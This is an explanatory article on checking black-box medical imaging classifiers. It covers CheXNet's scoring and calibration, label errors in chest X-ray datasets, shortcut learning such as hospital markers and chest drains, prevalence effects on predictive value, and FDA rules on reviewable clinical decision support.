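# Black-box diagnosis in medical imaging: what clinicians can verify, what audit trails record, and what explanation methods add

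## What an imaging classifier returns and what it would mean to check it

An imaging classifier is a computer model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or CT scan, and returns a score or label for one or more findings. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorized 1,039 AI imaging tools, nearly 80% of all the AI devices it had authorized, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

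Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot see how they get from input to output. Sometimes the manufacturer keeps the method secret, and sometimes the calculation involves millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask what the colleague saw, but cannot question a score of 0.62 for pneumonia in the same way. Hospitals and researchers try to compensate by recording what the system did and by producing explanations of why it did it, such as heat maps or written reasons. The information these records and explanations can provide depends on what the classifier returns.

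### CheXNet, step by step

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a Stanford University research model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model is now historical, but it is well documented and researchers still study it. Strick, Garcia and Huang (2025) rebuilt it in *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* and looked for algorithms that beat it. Among current products, DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool detects and localizes four categories of finding. The FDA cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Other companies, including Aidoc and Harrison.ai, are developing software that drafts the report itself. Aidoc's tool would cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. Harrison.ai's software is still investigational,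 according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

People sometimes use CheXNet as an example of a system that returns the bare word "pneumonia". That is a simplification. The model produced a probability, and its authors also published heat maps of the image areas that counted most towards it. Press coverage at the time mentioned both, for instance Ridley, in *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?*

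A typical frontal chest X-ray measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. CheXNet's software shrinks it to 224 by 224, less than 1% of the original pixel count, so the network receives a less detailed image than the one the radiologist sees on the monitor.

The small image then passes through a DenseNet, a type of neural network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers directly. This one has 121 layers and roughly seven million adjustable weights. Each layer uses the features from earlier layers to compute new ones, where a feature is a numerical summary of a pattern in the image. The last layer combines the features into a single number, z, which can take any value. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a number between 0 and 1, so a z of 0 becomes 0.5 and a z of 2 becomes about 0.88. The result is interpreted as the probability of pneumonia.

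The last step, turning a probability into a label, is easy to overlook because it involves no learning. Somebody picks a threshold and calls every film that scores above it positive. A film with a score of 0.62 is "pneumonia" at a threshold of 0.5 and "no pneumonia" at 0.7. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not report the threshold behind their published comparison, so a reader of the paper cannot reconstruct which films the model called positive.

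### What the training does to the score

The Stanford team trained CheXNet on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built the set at the US National Institutes of Health and labeled the images with software that searched radiologists' reports for disease names. The software gets some labels wrong. The Stanford team treated images labeled with pneumonia as positive and all others as negative. They used 98,637 images for training and 6,351 for choosing the best version of the network, and kept all of each patient's images in the same group.

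During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, known as the loss. For an image with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise) and predicted probability p, the loss is:

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Only one of the two terms counts for any given image. If the image has a pneumonia label, the penalty is −w₊ log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The weights are w₊ = N/(P + N) and w₋ = P/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative images in the training set.

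The loss is weighted because pneumonia is rare in this collection. Wang and colleagues counted 1,353 pneumonia images among the 112,120, so a network that labeled every image negative would be right almost 99% of the time. If the training portion has the same mix, w₊ is about 0.988 and w₋ is about 0.012. An error on a pneumonia film then adds around 82 times as much to the loss as an equally large error on any other film.

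This solves one problem and creates another. With these weights, the two groups of films carry equal force in total, as if half of all the X-rays showed pneumonia. It follows from the formula that a network which minimized this loss perfectly would return 0.5 for a film with a 1.2% chance of carrying the pneumonia label, and 0.9 for a film with a chance of about 10%. The score may still rank films very well from least to most suspicious. But a clinician who reads 0.9 as "nine in ten" would be badly wrong, unless somebody has corrected for the weights. (A second version of CheXNet, which scored all 14 diseases, used an unweighted loss and so avoids this particular distortion.)

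### The comparison with radiologists

For the main test, four Stanford radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience independently labelled 420 X-rays. They had no information about the patients and did not know how common each disease was in the set.

The team compared the readers using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the reader finds). F1 is low if either one is low. "Right" here meant agreement with another reader. Each film had five labels, four from radiologists and one from CheXNet. The team scored each reader against each of the other four labels in turn, then averaged the results, so each radiologist's score depended partly on agreement with CheXNet.

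CheXNet scored 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481), against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists (0.330 to 0.442). The estimated difference was 0.051 (0.005 to 0.084), an interval that narrowly excludes zero. The best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above the model, so "better than radiologists" overstates a result that shows only that CheXNet did better than their average. All the scores are low in absolute terms because the readers often disagreed about which films showed pneumonia.

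Published accounts describe more than one way to score the same films. Ridley's November 2017 article treats the radiologists' majority vote as the truth and uses a different measure of accuracy, on which CheXNet reached 0.788. The Stanford ML Group's project page describes both a majority-vote scheme and the F1 comparison. Rajpurkar and colleagues also pointed out that neither CheXNet nor the radiologists saw the patient's history or a lateral view, which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require.

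### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so vendors can offer several settings. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* gives one stroke tool's sensitivity as 89.2% on thin CT slices and 85.7% on thick ones, and mentions multiple operating points, which are in effect different thresholds.

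The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.788 that Ridley reported was an AUC, so CheXNet would have put such a pair in the right order about 79 times out of 100.

AUC measures only ranking, so it cannot detect the problem with CheXNet's weighted loss. That problem is one of calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the films it scores at 0.2 turn out to show the disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging medical models mainly on their ranking ability, calibration and usefulness for decisions. It also treats F1 as flawed for this purpose because F1 leaves out true negatives. These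 are the healthy people a classifier correctly clears, and clearing them is a large part of what a clinic needs from it.

The positive predictive value, also called precision, is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. It is the figure closest to a clinician's own question, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients tested. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, so a positive result is right half the time. At a hospital where only 10 of 1,000 have the disease, the same classifier flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time.

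### Triage, detection and diagnosis

What can be checked also depends on what the software is for. In the US, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists separate regulation numbers for triage software, diagnostic software, and software that combines detection with diagnosis.

Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue or alerts a specialist. Under the definition in FDA's *Product Classification*, it gives the user no other information from its image analysis. A radiologist sees that the software has flagged a head scan but has to find the reason unaided.

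Detection software marks places on the image that may be abnormal. These marks are the easiest output to inspect because the reader can look at each spot and agree or disagree, but they don't help the reader find anything the software missed. Diagnostic software also assesses how likely a disease is, what type it is, or how severe it is. In 2022 guidance, the FDA gave the example of a program that marks lung nodules on CT and adds a probability of malignancy to each one. A radiologist can confirm the nodule by eye but not the probability, because the image doesn't show it.

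In April 2026 the FDA turned down a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some of this software from premarket review. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused to treat detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable, because the two require different testing methods.

### Three questions about one output

Suppose the software scores a patient's X-ray at 0.62 and displays the label "pneumonia". A clinician that day, or an investigator a year later, might ask three questions about this result.

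Checking whether an output is correct requires a reference standard, meaning the evidence that testers accept as the truth, such as a biopsy, the patient's later course or the verdict of a panel of radiologists. From published accuracy figures, a clinician can learn how often such outputs are right, but not whether a particular one is. The FDA made a similar point in its reply to Harrison.ai, saying that for an individual patient, nobody may know the true disease state until after the output has led to a misdiagnosis. After a screening mammogram, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a true positive from a false one.

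**What did the system do?** This question covers which image file arrived, which version of the model processed it, what the score and threshold were, who saw the result, and what they wrote in the final report. The answers come from the audit trail, the stored records of what a system received, did and returned, and of what people did with the result. With the right image, weights and settings on file, an engineer could run CheXNet again and get the same score, which would fully answer this second question but not help answer the third.

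Asking why the classifier gave a film a score of 0.62 can mean asking which features of the film led to that score, or why the network learned to respond to those features during training. Both questions matter because networks can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. For example, if one hospital stamps its films with a particular marker and also treats sicker patients, a network can learn to give higher scores to films with that marker.

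Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A classifier can be right about a patient because it responded to the hospital's marker, and it can misdiagnose a patient whose records are in perfect order. It can also respond to exactly the patch of lung that a radiologist would point to and still be wrong, because pneumonia looks like several other conditions on an X-ray.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

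Explanation methods are attempts to answer the third question, and they need checking too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language-processing software, but its central distinction applies equally well to images. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Neither guarantees the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when somebody relies on it for a serious decision.

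They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. When its answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users do better with these highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation signals an error. The highlights therefore help users judge whether an answer is correct, even though they are designed to give a false account of why the system produced it. For the same reason, a study finding that clinicians are more accurate with heat maps doesn't show that the heat maps are faithful.

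The reverse case matters at least as much in medicine. If a network relies on a hospital's marker, a faithful explanation will point to the marker and look absurd to a radiologist. That absurdity is useful information that a method producing only sensible-looking explanations would hide.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing an explanation's faithfulness, because people who could recognize the model's real process would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with correct answers provided by people, because a good method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

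Explanations broadly come either from a separate procedure applied after training, called post-hoc, or from a model built to be readable from the start. CheXNet's heat maps, which were computed from the finished network, are post-hoc. A readable model might first score named clinical signs and then derive the diagnosis from those scores. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models, saying that their design makes their explanations more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg caution against assuming this. Researchers had regarded attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some pieces of the input above others, as readable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output. Jacovi and Goldberg think a supposedly readable model should face the same tests as a post-hoc method.

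They do not expect any method to pass such tests perfectly. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs it will not match what the model does. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. A heat map method might then be faithful enough for large pleural effusions but not for small nodules, and a radiologist would need to know which findings it can be used for.

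## Why a diagnostic label is hard to verify

The simplest way to check a classifier's label is to look at the same image. If the label is hip fracture, a radiologist can look for a break in the bone. If it is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air trapped between it and the chest wall), the radiologist can look for the lung's edge. Labels like these refer to something in the image that a trained person can find.

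Even for these labels, a second look at the X-ray is a less reliable check than one might expect. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes a Google Health project in which four radiologists read X-rays from two collections and a separate panel supplied the reference standard. The four readers found about 79% of the pneumothoraces in one collection and 52% in the other, which probably held harder cases. On one film, both the model and the panel found a pneumothorax that the individual readers had missed. A doctor who checked the model's answer by glancing at that film could easily have overruled a correct result. Pneumonia is even harder to verify. The radiologists in the CheXNet comparison disagreed so often that a second opinion might not have settled the diagnosis.

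Other outputs refer to nothing visible on the scan. In late November, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) covered new software that predicts breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. A radiologist cannot look for a cancer that has not formed yet. If the software gives a woman a 3% risk and she is still healthy five years later, the estimate may have been right or much too high. Only a calibration check on a large group of women can test such estimates.

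When clinicians can't confirm a label by examining the image, they have to rely on how well the software performed in testing. Those test results can also be unreliable, partly because the diagnoses that testers treat as correct may be wrong.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Wang and colleagues labeled ChestX-ray14 with software that processed only the reports, not the images. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner later examined 50 images for each label and published the results in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). The labels were mostly 10% to 30% less reliable than the dataset's documentation had stated.

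"Emphysema" usually means a lung disease that destroys the air sacs, but most of the images with that label in Oakden-Rayner's sample showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. The labeling software had matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. The 14-disease version of CheXNet achieved its highest AUC, 0.937, on this label. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported the figure as a success at detecting emphysema, and readers would have no reason to suspect that it largely measured detection of a different condition.

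Better text-reading software would fix only some label errors, because radiologists write reports with the patient's history in mind and may leave out findings that don't matter. For example, the labels in MURA, a Stanford collection of bone and joint X-rays, marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease, which is common and rarely urgent.

*VisualCheXbert* (2021) separates errors made by labeling software from differences between reports and images. One radiologist labeled chest X-rays from the written reports alone. Five others labeled the images, and their majority vote served as the ground truth. No software produced either set of labels, so any gap between them comes from the difference between reports and images.

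Newer datasets still have this problem. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists checked 120 images from each of two widely used collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They often changed "lung cancer" to "no finding", or to infection or fluid around the lung. The sample was small. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about one image in five, so some of their disagreement with the labels reflects images that are hard to read rather than wrong labels.

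Wrong labels harm both training and testing. Suppose 100 test films are labeled as pneumonia but 30 of them show no pneumonia. A perfect classifier would classify those 30 films as negative, but the test would count them as misses, so its measured sensitivity would be 70%. A classifier that had learned to copy the labeling software's mistakes would score higher.

Google had three radiologists review each test image and settle disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so that seniority would not decide the outcome. Steiner and Shetty noted that these discussions often identified difficult findings that only one of the three had initially spotted. The labels Google released cover four types of finding in 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images, about 4% of the collection, so the method suits testing much better than training. A panel can correct a careless reading, but its labels still depend on what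 experts can see in an X-ray, so they can't confirm a diagnosis the way a biopsy can.

### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

Even accurate labels would not show what a neural network had learned from them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated this using CheXNet's design and 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

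The team trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They then measured each network's AUC on films that it had not encountered in training:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

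The network trained on both hospitals' films had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, much higher than on either hospital's films separately. This is possible because AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia films, and the NIH supplied 80% of the others. Most pairs therefore consist of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it, and a network can rank those correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the films by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

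A network trained to recognize which hospital a film came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But cropping it out would not have helped much. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

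Within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, a network could also tell inpatient films from emergency department films, with no errors in 6,254. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they later inspected them. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was associated with the disease.

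A network could therefore use the hospital as a clue. To test whether it did, the team assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 at the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. It rose at the training hospitals because the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue, which was useless in Indiana.

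This experiment is more convincing than the raw comparison in the table, which has several weaknesses. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia films, so its figures are imprecise. Two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals showed no significant drop. Mount Sinai films were also labeled as pneumonia whenever the report raised it as a possibility, so the label didn't mean quite the same thing at each site.

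### Chest drains and COVID-19

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and some shortcuts work everywhere. For example, doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray and is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the effect by going through the errors of a reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces that the model missed had no drain. The team then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated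 pneumothorax can kill, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed it. (The example of a correctly detected pneumothorax in the original CheXNet paper also shows a chest tube, though one picture can't tell us whether the model relied on it.)

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built training sets from X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut for telling the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive cases were 408 images from journal figures and websites, and their negative cases came from ChestX-ray14. The system did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region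 of Spain. A second system, trained on the Spanish images, also did well on images from its own source and poorly on others, even though its positive and negative cases came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered two benign explanations for the drop in performance. One was that the network was too complex, but simpler networks showed the same drop. The other was that the label meant different things across datasets, since a patient can test positive for the virus and have a normal X-ray. They relabeled the Spanish images to count as positive only the cases where a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the drop remained.

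They also edited two X-rays, swapping the markers that show left and right between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive film's score as much. A marker could therefore outweigh everything else in the image, though one pair of films can't show how strongly markers affect a typical prediction.

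The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, because half of it disappeared at new hospitals and part of the rest could come from shortcuts that still worked there. For example, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals too. The researchers didn't measure how much these clues contributed, so the exact share is uncertain. There is better support for their warning that a model can pass a test at an outside hospital and still depend on shortcuts. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

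### Knees, beans and beer

A shortcut is hardest to spot when the answer sounds medically reasonable. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this difficulty by training networks on an absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether people abstained from refried beans or beer. The training set held more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

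Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reported that the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These scores are modest but clearly better than chance, and published models for real medical questions sometimes do no better. For instance, the NIH-trained pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.695 when tested at Mount Sinai.

An earlier paper by the same team suggests how a knee X-ray could contain information about eating beans. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that identified the clinical center where a knee X-ray was taken with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between centers. If eating habits differ too, a network could guess at diet by recognizing the center. Some of the signal could also come from the knees themselves, since men and women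 have different knees and may drink different amounts of beer. Either way, the prediction is not evidence of what beer does to a knee. Few readers would have questioned the same network if it had predicted "fast progression of arthritis" with an AUC of 0.73.

### Information that people cannot see

In the examples so far, a person who knew about the shortcut could see it in the image, as with a drain or a metal marker. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in medical images. They used three large chest X-ray collections and smaller sets of other scans. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, and the AUC on mammograms was 0.81. A network trained at one institution also worked on images from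 others.

The team then tested whether other factors could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases reached 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Black patients have higher average bone density, so the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, but the AUC stayed at about 0.95. Models trained on images from one machine or one hospital location could also predict race, which counts against the kind of scanner clue that Zech and colleagues had found. Only training on data with the same mix of diseases in each group made a large difference, lowering the AUC to 0.75, which is still well above chance.

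Next, the researchers degraded the images. With only one ninth of an X-ray, a network usually did almost as well as with the whole. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, it did better than chance. When the researchers filtered out everything but the finest texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the network still performed well. After these tests, the researchers still could not say which features carried the information.

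*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on heart ultrasound videos. The networks predicted age and sex well at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The paper attributes the networks' limited success with race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Ultrasound is a different kind of image, so these weaker results don't contradict the X-ray results, but they are a reason not to assume that every scan reveals race.

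A diagnosis is hard to verify when a network might be using information about the patient's race without anyone noticing. In earlier work, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their own finding that models can detect race from medical images, and argued that models appear to use race in producing these unequal results. That is plausible, but their experiments showed only that the information is available and didn't test whether a pneumonia or cancer model uses it. A radiologist reviewing such a model's output can't tell from the image whether the model used race, and removing the information first looks impractical if it survives cropping, blurring and shrinking.

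### Whether newer models still use shortcuts

Many of these studies used older networks such as DenseNet-121. Newer imaging products often start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on a broad collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. More varied training data might weaken shortcuts that depend on one hospital. But a foundation model can learn its own shortcuts, and every product built on it could inherit them.

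*SHORTKIT-ML*, published in April 2026, is a set of tools for looking for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to summarize images. Developers often leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, so if an embedding records which scanner took the picture, the classifier can use that information. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites earlier evidence that demographic traits can be recovered from radiology embeddings. This makes inherited shortcuts a realistic risk, but finding a trait in an embedding does not show that a diagnostic product uses it.

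Recent evidence on conventional networks is more direct. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still classified them. A network that can find disease in a chest X-ray when the relevant parts are hidden must be using something else. The chest X-ray results gave strong evidence of such shortcuts. The AUCs for glaucoma, an eye disease, gave no sign of them, but the paper warns that a network can use the wrong feature inside the right region. This problem also limits what heat maps can reveal.

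Better data seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained networks to detect particular shortcuts and ran them on four COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases. The other three collections, curated by medical professionals, passed the same tests. However, passing rules out only the shortcuts tested for, and the previous examples include several that nobody thought of until after the fact.

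### Failures that an average hides

A model can also be accurate overall but unreliable for a particular kind of patient. In the chest drain example, the overall AUC did not show that the model performed worse on untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification because the data does not separately label the group on which the model performs poorly.

A network for detecting hip fractures did worse on some types of fracture despite excellent overall results. It was trained on high-quality data from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, had an AUC of 0.994, and found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, it had found 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in a less common location. The 38 subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses (about four of about 12). A tired doctor is also most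 likely to overlook subtle fractures, so help would be most useful there.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. The most thorough is to decide in advance which subtypes matter and label all of them in the test set. This takes a lot of expert time and misses any subtype nobody thought of. A second is to have an expert look for patterns in the model's errors. This is how the drains were discovered, but a rare subtype may produce too few errors to notice.

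The third method is to let an algorithm group the images by the network's internal features and then compare error rates between the groups. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where only 17% of images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On the MURA bone X-rays, it failed to separate the subtypes the radiologist had already identified.

Hospitals can easily compare a model's results by age, sex or scanner if they have recorded those things, but many failures are linked to unrecorded differences in how an image was made. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that grouping images automatically by a network's internal features may miss the differences that cause errors, because training encourages the network to ignore irrelevant variation between images. Some training methods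 improve a network's results for its worst-served group, but they usually need someone to define the groups first. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes CAPRA, a method intended to identify relevant groups when those definitions are missing.

### The same label in two hospitals

The predictive value of a positive result changes with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. A positive result could therefore mean very different things in different places, even if the labels are right, the network uses real signs of disease, and it works equally well for everyone.

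Take the earlier example of a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The formula for its positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a ward where 30% of patients have pneumonia, 300 out of 1,000 are ill. The classifier flags 270 of them and 70 of the 700 without pneumonia, so a positive result is right 270 times out of 340, or about 79% of the time. In a screening program where 1% have pneumonia, a positive result is right only 8% of the time, as in the earlier example.

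A positive result from this classifier multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.90/0.10 = 9 in both settings, raising them from 3:7 to 27:7 on the ward and from 1:99 to 9:99 in the screening program. The image supplies the same amount of evidence in both places, but patients on the ward were much more likely to have pneumonia before the test. Among patients with a negative result, about 4.5% on the ward actually have pneumonia, compared with about 0.1% in the screening program.

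A clinician who knows the local prevalence can do this calculation, at least roughly. But the screen shows "pneumonia" in both cases, and published sensitivity and specificity may not hold at the clinician's hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested networks that detect pneumonia, setting the threshold separately at each hospital so that the network would catch 95% of cases. For the network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, a positive result raised the probability of pneumonia from about 34% to 49% at Mount Sinai, and from 1.2% to 1.5% at the NIH. Specificity was low at both hospitals and lower at the NIH, so prevalence alone does not explain the gap between 49% and 1.5%.

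## What regulators require to be explained, disclosed and logged

A clinician who cannot confirm a score by looking at the scan needs other information, such as how the manufacturer tested the software and which version produced the result. Regulators decide much of what manufacturers must provide. In the United States, the FDA focuses on how well imaging software performs. The European Union also requires evidence of performance, and its AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for logging and human oversight. Neither the US nor the EU clearly requires manufacturers to explain why a classifier gave one patient's scan a particular score.

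### The US rule on reviewable advice

Clinical decision support software advises health professionals about patients, for example by warning that two drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of this software out of the US legal definition of a medical device, so it can go on sale without the FDA's permission. The exemption is for software that shows the basis for its advice, but imaging software cannot qualify.

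The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document from January, sets out how the agency interprets the law's four criteria. To escape device regulation, software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
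3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An imaging classifier fails the criterion on images, however good its explanations are. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, CT scans, photographs of skin, and even pictures taken for another purpose if software analyzes them for a medical one. Measuring a nodule or enhancing a picture also counts as analysis.

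A radiologist's written report, by contrast, counts as medical information. Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave two examples of the distinction in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. In the first, a program drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, and a professional then revises it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program. In the second, the same program produces the findings itself by analyzing the image, which makes it a device that the FDA will oversee.

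Many imaging products also fail the criterion on recommendations. The FDA distinguishes between offering a professional some options and returning a specific diagnosis or instruction. A program that highlights abnormalities in a scan and rates their severity fails this criterion. If only one option makes clinical sense, the agency tolerates a single recommendation, provided that the software meets the other criteria. A program that ranks several possible diagnoses for an abnormality in an image would meet the criterion on recommendations, but it would still be a device because it analyzes an image.

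### What the FDA means by a reviewable basis

The guidance is still useful for imaging because it describes what a professional would need to check a recommendation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the inputs and explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. Professionals should be able to judge whether the data resemble their own patients' data. The output should also include relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted data.

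One of the agency's examples is a hypothetical program that reads a patient's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labeling describes its purpose, users and outputs, and the decision is not urgent, but the program still fails the independent-review criterion. It does not show the professional which information from the record it considers or which key variables influenced its recommendations. It also does not show whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.

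That last objection is a modest demand to know why the software produced its answer. The FDA accepts a general summary of the method, which can be as broad as "AI/ML techniques" if that suits the user, and it has no test for whether the variables a program names are the ones that drove its output. A plausible explanation might therefore pass without being faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

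Urgency can make independent review impossible. The FDA gives the example of a program that applies a stroke algorithm to a radiologist's reported findings and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. The FDA still considers the program a device even though it doesn't analyze the image, partly because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it did not flag, which gets worse under time pressure.

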